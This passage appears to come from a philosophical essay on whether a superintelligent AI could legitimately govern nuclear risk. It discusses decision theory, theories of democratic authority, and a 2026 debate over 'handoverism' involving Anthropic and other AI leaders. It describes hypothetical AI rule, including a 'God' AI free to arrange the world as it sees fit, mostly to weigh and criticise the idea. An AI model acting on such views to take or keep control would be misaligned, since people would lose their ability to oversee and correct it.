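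The result also depends on whom the regulator counts. The weapons in case 2 kill 1,000 people a year in expectation. If only the 100 million citizens of one country are in danger, each has a 1 in 1,250 chance of dying in a detonation over an 80-year life, far above the usual limits. Averaged over the world's 8 billion people, the same deaths give each person a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000, so the policy passes.

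A worse defect of a per-person limit is that it doesn't distinguish separate deaths from a catastrophe that kills everyone. A one-in-a-million risk to each of 8 billion people could mean that about 8,000 people die in separate accidents, or it could mean a one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies. The alleged estimate before the Trinity test, a three-in-a-million chance of global catastrophe, would have met the limit of 1 in 100,000.

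### Total welfare and Harsanyi's theorem

A decider could add up what everyone stands to gain and lose instead of limiting each person's risk. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this in 1955. He assumed that everyone's preferences among lotteries fit expected utility theory, that a social planner's preferences do too, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. From these assumptions, he proved that the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

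If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, the planner must give them the same score, so the score depends only on each person's expected utility. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of its values for the two, and the planner's score must be the average of its two scores as well. A score that behaves this way for every possible mixture of lotteries is a weighted sum of individual expected utilities, plus a constant that never affects a choice.

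Under these assumptions, the planner has no risk attitude of their own, so all the caution in public policy comes from the utilities of the people it affects. Suppose a harm must fall on one of two people and would be equally bad for either. A planner who weights them equally is indifferent between picking the victim and tossing a coin, but the coin toss seems fairer, as Thoma (2022) notes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*.

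The theorem does not make the weights equal. Without further conditions, some could be zero or even negative, and setting them requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. The quantities being added may not be welfare, either. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives the example of a smoker who prefers to keep smoking although stopping would be better for him overall. Anyone who follows Buchak's theory also violates the theorem's assumption about expected utility.

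The most troublesome assumption for nuclear policy is that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which the experts in the Carnegie Endowment's workshops did not.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls also proposed that people judge social arrangements from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member of society they will turn out to be. Buchak (2017) shows in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* that their judgment then depends heavily on how they treat risk. Under her Policy X, 20 per cent of people have lives with a utility of 1, 50 per cent have 4, 29 per cent have 6 and 1 per cent have 7. Under Policy Y, everyone has 4.

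| How people choose behind the veil | Policy X | Policy Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi: an equal chance of being anyone, expected utility | 4.01 | 4 | X |
| Rawls: no probabilities, only the worst position counts | 1 | 4 | Y |
| Buchak: an equal chance of being anyone, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 3.10 | 4 | Y |

On Buchak's view, the interests of the worse off count for more than those of the better off, but everyone's count for something. Reasonable people have different attitudes to risk, so she still has to say which one to use. She draws her answer from choices that one person makes for another. In one example, an acquaintance has hurt a shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice is safe and does little. Buchak thinks that people may gamble on heat for themselves but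 should choose ice for the acquaintance, even if they learn that most people would take the gamble, as long as a sizeable minority would not. Her rule is that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

A government or an AI that decides for strangers could follow this rule, but it would have to decide what counts as reasonable. Buchak's example of unreasonable caution is a person who always stays at home for fear of a car accident, and she accepts that nobody can draw a precise line. Where the line falls matters a great deal in case 1, because the strike's break-even probability is 1 in 2,250 under one of the previous section's two cautious risk functions and 1 in 1.3 million under the other.

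Choosing behind the veil may remove this caution altogether. Buchak applies her argument to policies with certain results, so it has to be extended to cover a strike, whose results are uncertain. In the simplest extension, each person behind the veil works out their own chance of dying as one of 8 billion people. That chance is 1 in 80,000 if the government refrains, and about 1 in 123,000 if it strikes with a 1 in 2,000 chance of escalation. If survivors are unaffected, each person faces only two outcomes, life and death, so even a very cautious person prefers the smaller chance of death, and everyone chooses the strike. Their break-even probability of escalation is then back at 1 in 1,125, whatever their risk function.

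The cautious adviser from the previous section rejected the same strike after weighing the total toll, fearing the outcome in which 90 million people die together. Behind the veil, people who think only about their own survival have no reason to care whether deaths come together or separately. In reality, survivors would suffer from famine and the loss of their institutions, which would make the strike less attractive. But a decider who wants to be cautious about catastrophe as such may still have to overrule what every individual would choose for themselves. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) raises a related objection to Buchak's approach, that it leads to choices that violate the unanimous preferences of rational individuals.

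The answer also depends on what people behind the veil assume about their chances of being any particular person. Weithman (2025) points out in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that Buchak's defence of her view depends on a version of Harsanyi's premise that they should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Stefánsson (2019) argues in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* that if they don't know the chances and dislike not knowing, as most people do, the argument leads to a form of egalitarianism.

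### One choice or a hundred

Under Buchak's rule, we defer to a person's own risk attitude when we know it, and a governing AI might know everyone's. Thoma asks whether an artificial agent should use that knowledge. Her "moral proxy problem" is that such an agent acts on someone's behalf, but it is often unclear whose. A self-driving car could act for its owner, who would otherwise have made each decision at the wheel, or for the designers and regulators, who settle thousands of such decisions at once.

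In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects many people to choose the certain rescue, and finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. Now suppose that a designer has to set one policy for 100 independent emergencies of this kind. Always choosing the certain rescue now looks unreasonable, because it saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has a less than 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100.

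The same risk function can produce both verdicts, as it did for Sheila the birdwatcher. Someone who squares probabilities values a single gamble at only 0.75 lives (3 × 0.25), but values the policy of gambling in all 100 emergencies at about 142 lives.

Engineers usually build artificial agents to maximise the expected score on some objective, which makes them risk-neutral in each choice. Thoma argues that this tacitly sides with the designer. Letting owners choose their own risk settings would respect reasonable disagreement about risk, but in the rescue example it would save about 50 fewer people in every 100 emergencies. If the machines follow the designer's view, they will sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain, and companies or governments will control choices that individuals used to make.

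I think the designer has the better case when nobody knows in advance which victim they will be. With one victim at the first accident and three at the second, a random victim has a 25 per cent chance of rescue under the cautious policy and 37.5 per cent under the gamble. The designer's case is weaker if the same remote villages always lose out.

Neither solution carries over to a nuclear strike. Citizens can't each have their own setting, because the government either launches the missile or doesn't. The designer's argument depends on outcomes averaging out over many independent choices, but Hansson gives nuclear war as an example of a disaster too large to average out, even if every human decision maximized expected utility. So even if an AI was right to be risk-neutral in 100 rescues, it would need a different reason to be risk-neutral about a strike.

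### Why there is no neutral average

A governing AI might try to avoid taking sides by averaging everyone's beliefs and everyone's values, then choosing the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a country is considering a treaty to ban tactical nuclear weapons. Group A wants the country's own weapons gone and is confident that inspectors will find them all. Group B wants to keep a secret stock while the enemy disarms, and is equally confident that the inspectors will miss it. Both groups assign a value of zero to not signing.

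| | Chance that inspections work | Value of signing if they work | Value of signing if they fail | Expected value of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | +9 | −11 | +7 |
| Group B | 10% | −11 | +9 | +7 |
| Average | 50% | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every citizen wants to sign, but the AI refuses. Changing the weights does not help much, because the AI still refuses as long as each group has between about 32 and 68 per cent of the total weight.

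The AI could instead average the two final verdicts, get +7, and sign. But then it would not value outcomes consistently. In this average, a disarmed country contributes +3.5 if inspections work, because group A dominates the calculation in that case. If inspections failed and the country ended up disarmed for some other reason, the same outcome would contribute −4.5. Under standard expected utility theory, an outcome's value cannot switch from good to bad depending on which state of the world produces it.

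A cleverer formula would not solve the problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They proved that if such a procedure must adopt any belief that everyone shares, and must never choose an option when everyone would prefer another, then the group's beliefs must be those of one member, a dictator.

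Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without requiring the group to combine beliefs and values separately. He assumed that the group, like its members, maximises expected utility with its own probabilities. If the group must also adopt every strict preference that all its members share, and the members' beliefs and values are diverse enough, then either its beliefs or its values must match a single member's. Under a stronger condition, which also covers cases where some or all members are indifferent, no group beliefs and values can satisfy the requirements.

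### Agreement for incompatible reasons

These proofs rely on the Pareto principle, that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers. Mongin later argued that the principle is too broad, because it covers "spurious unanimity", in which people want the same thing for incompatible reasons. The two groups in the treaty example disagree about both what the treaty will do and what it ought to do, and these disagreements cancel out. Mongin showed that whenever two people hold different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for opposite reasons.

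Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each will fight only if he is more than 83 per cent sure of winning, and they can't both be right about that. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, mentions a war that both sides choose because each is confident of winning.

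Gilboa and colleagues avoid the impossibility by applying the Pareto principle only to choices in which everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The group's values must then be a weighted sum of individual values, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its beliefs must be a weighted average of individual beliefs. An AI that combined values and beliefs this way could refuse the treaty without breaking any rule it ought to follow.

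Averaging beliefs can still give a badly wrong answer when people have different evidence. One of Mongin's examples uses an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 5 per cent. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 5 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both answer 5 per cent, the observer can infer that both balls were white and the number is certainly even, yet the average of their answers is still 5 per cent.

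For this reason, *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) treats combining values as an ethical problem and combining beliefs as a problem about evidence, and solves them separately. This approach suits a governing AI well. If two groups disagreed about inspectors, the AI could find out why, study the inspectors' record and form a better estimate instead of averaging the groups' guesses. It would still need to decide how much weight to give each group's values, and evidence about inspectors would not help with that.

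Better evidence would also break up the agreement on the treaty. Group A wants to sign only if the chance that inspections work is above 55 per cent, and group B only if it is below 45 per cent, so no single probability would lead both to sign. Under the test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), unanimous agreement counts only if some shared belief could justify the choice for everyone, so this agreement would not count. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler reason that tastes cannot be wrong, but that when people hold incompatible beliefs, at least one of them must be mistaken.

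Anyone who applies this test gains a reason to overrule a unanimous public, but Mongin would not go that far. He distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, under which political decisions are legitimate only if they originate with the people, and he does not think spurious agreement undermines democratic sovereignty. The citizens could still have the right to sign the treaty even if their agreement gives an outside observer no reason to think it wise.

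## Does a better judge have the right to decide?

An AI could correctly judge that a treaty is bad and still have no right to stop the citizens from signing it. Suppose a governing AI estimates the chance of escalation better than any general staff and weighs gains against dangers better than any cabinet. Would this give it authority, meaning a right to give orders that other people have a duty to obey? Philosophers have asked a version of this question about human experts since Plato.

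### Experts and bosses

Plato compared democracy to a ship whose sailors have never studied navigation, yet fight over the helm and dismiss the one real navigator as a stargazer. John Stuart Mill made a milder proposal in 1861. He wanted nearly everyone to have a vote, but educated people to have several. Political philosophers now call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy".

David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), divides the case for epistocracy into three claims: some political decisions are better than others regardless of who makes them, some people know better than others which these are, and those people should therefore rule. Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the conclusion, replying to the would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient needs an operation, but that does not entitle the doctor to operate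 on a patient who refuses.

Estlund thinks that power over other people needs a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which leaves out crazy and vicious ones. Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes fails this test. Educated voters may know more than others, but they may also share biases that nobody has identified and that no statistical correction would remove. A citizen could raise the same objection to an AI, whose judgement comes from training data and goals that a particular company chose. The objection holds as long as a reasonable person could suspect such a bias, even if the suspicion is wrong.

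Estlund still thinks competence matters. A coin toss would treat everyone equally, but few people would let one settle the law, so he bases democracy's authority partly on its tendency to do better than chance. If a cabinet's decisions about nuclear risk were no better than coin tosses, it would lose that basis for its authority.

Estlund also believes that people can come under authority without agreeing to it. In his example, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. Refusing would be wrong, so the passenger has a duty to obey even if he refuses. An AI that detects an incoming missile and orders a city to take shelter might have authority of this kind. But the flight attendant's authority covers one task for a few hours, and everyone can see what the emergency is. In case 1, people disagree about whether the emergency is the war, as it is for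 the soldiers at the front, or the planned strike, as it is for a neutral country downwind. The example therefore supports an order to take shelter much better than an order to launch.

### Reasonable disagreement and an equal say

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls explained why people who reason well and in good faith still disagree. The evidence is often complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may still weigh them differently, depending in part on their experience of life. Rawls called these sources of disagreement the "burdens of judgement".

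A superintelligence could do much of the work of assessing complex evidence, but people would still weigh the same considerations differently. The two advisers agreed that a strike had a 1 in 2,000 chance of escalating, yet gave opposite advice. If both advisers are reasonable, some reasonable person will object to any limit between 1 in 2,250 and 1 in 1,125, but the state still needs a limit.

Rawls thought political power is legitimate when officials use it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. A citizen can endorse the constitution and detest a particular law, so a limit on risk could be legitimate even if many people think it is too high. This standard does not clearly rule out letting an AI set the limit, since many democracies already let an unelected central bank set interest rates. However, the legislature can change the bank's mandate,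 and most people survive a bad interest rate and can demand a better one. A citizen could reasonably refuse to endorse a constitution under which nobody can ever replace the body that decides how much risk to their life is acceptable.

Thomas Christiano gives a more direct argument for democracy in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He holds that institutions must advance people's interests equally and that people must be able to see that they do, a requirement he calls "public equality". People misunderstand one another's interests and favour their own, often without noticing, so no one can safely rely on a ruler's assurance that everybody counted equally. An equal vote is a form of equal treatment that everyone can see. A governing AI might give every citizen equal weight, but citizens who could not follow its reasoning would have to trust its claim that it did.

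Even if no human ruled over another under an AI, the AI could still treat everyone's judgement as worthless. An absolute monarch treats subjects this way even though none of them rules over another. Some humans would also have trained the AI, so people under it might not be equal even to one another.

Equal votes are less convincing as a form of equality when some voters face much more danger than others. Suppose that 51 per cent of voters live in remote valleys and 49 per cent live in cities that an enemy would target. The valley voters could approve a military strike whose worst consequences would fall almost entirely on the cities. In ordinary politics, one of the main reasons for the losing side to accept defeat is that it can wait for the next election. That reason does not apply to the people who would be killed, whose interests matter most in the decision.

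That weakens a majority's authority over catastrophic risks, but it does not transfer the authority to an AI, since people killed by an AI's decision cannot appeal either. It also does not always favour caution, because if the government refrains in case 1, the 100,000 people who die will not vote again. But the survivors could still replace the government and change the policy, whereas an escalated war might destroy the institutions they would need to do so.

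### Judging rulers by their results

Richard Arneson denies that people have a basic right to a vote. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that a vote is a small amount of power over other people, and that nobody is entitled to such power unless giving it to them produces better results than the alternatives. He thinks a society should distribute political power in whatever way best protects people's fundamental rights over time. Philosophers call this the instrumental view. Its supporters can still favour democracy if it works best.

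Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) compares voters to a jury. If the jurors in a murder trial ignored the evidence, or convicted the defendant because they disliked his religion, it would be unjust to enforce their verdict. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to have their lives seriously harmed by incompetent deciders, or by decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. This avoids Estlund's objection because Brennan agrees that knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to rule, but argues that ignorance can disqualify people from ruling.

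The principle is persuasive in case 1, because the 90 million people in danger have at least as strong a claim to a competent decision-maker as a single defendant does. But disqualifying a cabinet does not give an AI the right to decide in its place. If no human body is fit to decide when to use tactical nuclear weapons, perhaps nobody should have them.

Brennan has also suggested that everyone should vote, take a short test of political knowledge and give some personal details. Statisticians would then estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had got full marks. This resembles Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is also based on what people would want if they knew more. On questions of risk, the estimate could be wrong in a way that is hard to detect. If people who know more about politics are also more willing by temperament to take risks, the statisticians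 would overestimate how much risk a better-informed public would accept, because they would attribute the effect of temperament to knowledge.

An instrumentalist must also consider the chance that the AI is worse than it looks. The table compares a century of human rule with a permanent handover under two sets of illustrative risks. An "unsound" AI is one that will certainly cause a catastrophe within the century and that no one can remove.

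| | Higher risks | Lower risks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe per year under people | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of catastrophe per year under a sound AI | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Chance over a century under people | 63% | 9.5% |
| Chance over a century under a sound AI | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Handover lowers the total risk if the chance of an unsound AI is below | 60% | 8.6% |

The sound AI is ten times safer than people in both columns, but the amount of doubt about its soundness at which handover is still worthwhile differs by a factor of seven. Suppose the AI has a 5 per cent chance of being unsound, and ten more years of testing would reduce this. With the lower risks, waiting is worthwhile if it brings the chance down to about 4.1 per cent or less. With the higher risks, ten years under human rule are so dangerous that even perfect testing would not justify the delay. The instrumental case therefore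 depends heavily on how well people have managed these risks so far, which is an empirical question.

It also depends on a standard for comparing results. A bold citizen and a cautious one can agree on every number in the table except the harm an unsound AI would do, since one may regard permanent tyranny as far worse than the other does. They may then disagree about which ruler gives better results. Arneson can answer that the correct moral standard is correct whether or not people accept it. But then the AI would govern by a standard that many of its subjects reject and cannot check, which is the situation Estlund asked about.

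### Authority over risks that cross borders

If a body like the United Nations had its own authority, it could represent the foreigners whom a strike endangers but who cannot vote in the country that launches it.

The legal basis for that authority is the consent of states. UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), argue that such consent is not enough for legitimacy. Many governments do not represent their people, and weak states often agree to rules because powerful states leave them little choice. Buchanan and Keohane also think it unreasonable to require worldwide democracy, because it is not feasible at present and, under that requirement, no international body could be legitimate.

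Their own standard requires an institution to have the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must not persistently violate basic human rights, it must provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative, and it must keep to its rules and stated goals. Outsiders must have enough reliable information to judge its work and be able to challenge the terms on which it is held accountable.

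The UN treats people unequally. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu has one vote for about 10,000 people and India has one vote for about 1.4 billion. In the Security Council, the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom can each veto any binding decision. The same five states are the nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so governments that create much of the nuclear danger can block action against it. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it does not bind the nuclear-armed states because none of them has joined it.

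A good argument for the veto is that without it, a majority of the council could authorise force against a nuclear power and start the war that the council exists to prevent. But that argument covers only the use of force, so it doesn't justify letting the five states block an inspection or an inquiry. It also doesn't explain why France should have a veto and India, which also has nuclear weapons, should not. In an earlier paper on preventive war (2004), Buchanan and Keohane suggested that a coalition of democratic states might act as a second authority when the council is deadlocked. People in the target country, and in most of the countries downwind, would have no more say in that coalition than they now have in the council.

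International courts have not filled the gap. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful. In 1996 the court found that it would generally be unlawful, but could not say definitively whether it would be unlawful for a state acting in self-defence when its survival was at stake. A government close to defeat could claim to be in that position.

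A governing AI that managed nuclear risk better than the UN would provide a benefit that people could not get elsewhere, which might count in its favor under Buchanan and Keohane's standard. But the standard also requires that democratic states continue to consent and that outsiders can check the institution's work. Continuing consent would be meaningless under a singleton that nobody could overrule. Buchanan and Keohane also meant their standard for bodies with limited powers, such as the World Trade Organization, and an authority that could compel every state would have to meet a higher one.

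### The handover debate of 2026

These arguments became a public controversy in the last three months of 2026. In October, the influential essayist Scott Alexander published *Against Against Handover*, which distinguishes two ideas. Parekh (2026) summarises them in *AI*, the first of three newsletter posts on the subject. "Successionism" is the view that AI should succeed humans as the ruler of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. "Handoverism" is the view that people should keep putting their own interests first, but that putting aligned AIs in control may be the best way to serve those interests. (An aligned AI is one whose goals fit those of the people it is meant to serve.) Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

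Letting an AI govern is most attractive if the state is simply a service provider. People want clean water, safe streets and protection from invasion, and few care whether a person or a machine provides them. If an AI can do the work of ministries and courts better, automating government seems no stranger than automating a factory.

The comparison works for services whose purpose everyone accepts. A water company can meet a safety standard, but somebody else has to decide how safe the water must be. Setting a limit on nuclear risk is like setting that standard. Customers can also change suppliers or claim compensation when a service fails. Under a singleton there is no other supplier, and many people would not survive a nuclear war to claim compensation.

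Alexander describes five forms of AI rule, which Parekh places on a scale that starts with today's human control and runs through "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman" to "God". According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Alexander seems to favour "God". If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and he asks why they should not tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

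The other four names come from politics and religion, and taken at face value, each suggests a different way of setting the limit on risk. Kemal Atatürk modernised Turkey from above, so a Kemalist AI might impose a limit that voters were not ready to accept, perhaps intending to return power to them later. A president normally works within laws that other people make, but an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval, so "President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI model, could make the decision in case 1 alone.

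A parliament of several AIs would have to combine its members' views, and if they differed about both probabilities and values, the impossibility results of Hylland, Zeckhauser and Mongin would apply. In libertarian theory, a night-watchman state does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. A night-watchman AI would resemble the Sysop of 2001, and it too would need a limit on accidental harm. In the "God" form, the AI would choose that limit along with everything else, so the question would no longer be part of human politics.

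### Consent and permanent losers

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, published her reply on 11 November, three weeks after she moved to San Francisco. An employee of a large AI company had told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everybody dying. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, as does a larger share of people in core roles inside them. The estimate is a well-placed observer's impression from conversations, not a measurement.

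Teslo cannot see where most of humanity would consent to such a regime, though a worldwide referendum could in principle meet this objection. She also objects that people would no longer direct their own civilisation, however well the AI looked after them, and a referendum would not change that. Finally, she doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, which Alexander's preferred form of the regime requires.

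Both objections apply to acceptable risk. People who accept a high limit today may want a lower one after a near miss or having children, and self-determination includes being able to make that change. A benevolent AI might follow their new preference, but if it were free to arrange the world as it saw fit, it could also decide that the near miss had made them irrationally afraid. It might be right, but Teslo's point is that the decision would no longer be theirs.

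The blogger Jack Despain Zhou (2026) goes further in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denying that any person or group has a single, coherent will that a machine could carry out. He regards each individual, society and AI as a coalition of wills struggling for control, often productively. No settlement can let all of them win, he argues, so permanent peace means "permanent losers", who are right to reject their disempowerment. He refuses his consent and concludes that no single force can be trusted with authority over everyone.

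The impossibility results support part of this, since they suggest that an AI that claims to act on humanity's will has already favoured some people over others. But Zhou's defence of conflict is least convincing for nuclear weapons. The losers of a political struggle can try again, but a nuclear war between two of his coalitions would kill millions of people within hours. Someone could share his distrust of a single ruler and still want an authority strong enough to prevent that war.

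His refusal to consent raises the problem that Hansson found in giving everyone a veto, because people who believe that human rule will end in catastrophe can refuse to consent to that too. But people who want a handover can keep making their case if they lose the argument, while those who oppose it may get no second chance once it has happened.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that people do not want a handover and that it is not a good solution. But he argues that every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most AI companies understand this and have no better plan, so they talk about doing "something democratic" and hope to work out the details later.

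One alternative Mowshowitz discusses comes from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Barak wants people to keep control by monitoring AIs, and he wants aligned AIs to stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to prevent them from endangering the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but notes that the plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

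Mowshowitz's argument is about what is possible, so it cannot show that a handover would be legitimate. If a captain sails a ship into a storm without asking the passengers, their only choice may be to obey or drown. That gives them good reason to obey, but it does not prove that the captain had the right to leave port. If Mowshowitz is right, the decision that most needs public authority is whether to build a superintelligence in the first place. If he is wrong, it is probably because some arrangement for sharing power is more stable than he expects.

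### The dispute about Anthropic

The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. It cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. It also described a slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that presented the company's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

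According to Mills, supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars. They think it logical for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, and they would apply the same reasoning to an AI that prevents disasters better than people do. The statistics for cars come from a very large number of journeys, but no such record exists for nuclear escalation, so people would have to accept the AI's superiority on indirect evidence. Regulators also choose how safe the car must be, whereas the government in case 1 has to choose the level of safety itself.

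Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, he favoured handing "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI and added that society would need time to adapt. The same month, he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries used them first. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei has often publicly advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

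Executives at rival companies took the opposite side. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, called support for handover a "silent consensus" and told Axios it was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expected a handover thought it was good. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the view.

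Amodei answered the same day in a long post on X. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* for Newsweek, reported that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will" to AI, and argued that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". According to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*, he called government by AI a "terrible idea" and said the case against autocracy applies equally to it. His position is close to Estlund's, since he rejects AI rule even if an AI would govern more efficiently.

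He treated automating particular tasks as a separate question. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes his examples of "driving a car, designing a cancer drug, or writing software end-to-end", and he thought automating such tasks was clearly desirable in many cases. He also thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, adds that he wanted governments, companies, individuals and society at large to share these decisions rather than leave them to any single body.

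The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks. On LessWrong, Connor Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) called support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from the much more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz found Amodei's post consistent with his other public statements. The closest thing to a contradiction he found was the 2023 slide, and he doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval.

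The public remarks fit the denial if "life-critical" refers to tasks such as driving or surgery, where people have already decided what counts as success. The distinction between performing a task and governing becomes hard to apply with nuclear weapons. An AI performs a task when it estimates the chance of escalation, but it governs when it decides how much of that risk the country will accept. If the AI has six minutes to recommend a response to an apparent attack, and the president has always followed its recommendations, who has the formal right to decide may make little difference. Amodei's principle would rule out giving the AI that right, but would not by itself prevent people from getting into the habit of obeying the AI.

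In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that the company's whole project is undemocratic because nobody voted to build machines to replace people, and nobody would. Democracies do not usually require a vote before inventors develop something, and they did not for the car or the computer. Requiring one is more reasonable for a technology that its own makers think could kill everyone, because the danger then extends to people who will never use it.

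### What Americans told pollsters

Some evidence supports Lovely's prediction about how people would vote. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) published the main results on 28 November.

| Position, as Teslo summarises it | Share of respondents |
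|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

Chance alone would usually move a result from a sample of this size by only two or three percentage points, so the majorities against AI rule are real if the sample was sound. But the answers vary with the question. At least 9 per cent of respondents want humans to make all major decisions but did not reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Some may have been unsure, and others may dislike the idea but think they could live with it.

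The poll also did not measure what people would accept in return for safety. The phrase "all major decisions" could make respondents think of a missile launch or a change in the tax code. Someone who generally wants humans to decide might answer differently if told that an AI would halve the chance of nuclear war. Brennan would add that most respondents have had little reason to study the subject. This would matter little to Estlund and Christiano, who value people's right to decide rather than the quality of their answers. The poll is strong evidence that Americans have not consented to a handover, but only weak evidence about whether one would be good for them.

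Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the world's population. A governing superintelligence would bind everyone else too, and their opinions may differ.

Public opinion could also change. Suppose that in ten years 59 per cent of people in every country voted for a permanent handover. The vote would be more legitimate than a decision by one company, but it would also be the last vote on the subject. Mill, who wanted extra votes for the educated, held that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void because it uses a person's freedom to abolish that freedom. A handover would also bind the 41 per cent who voted against it and everyone born later.

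## How well governments, voters and AI systems have judged nuclear risk

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of how well people manage catastrophic risks. No state has used one in war since August 1945, but some of that success may have been luck. AI systems have never governed anything, so the evidence about them comes from war games and questionnaires.

### International bodies

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once these controls were working, the United States would destroy its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted states to give up their bombs first and agree on controls later, and it insisted on keeping its veto.

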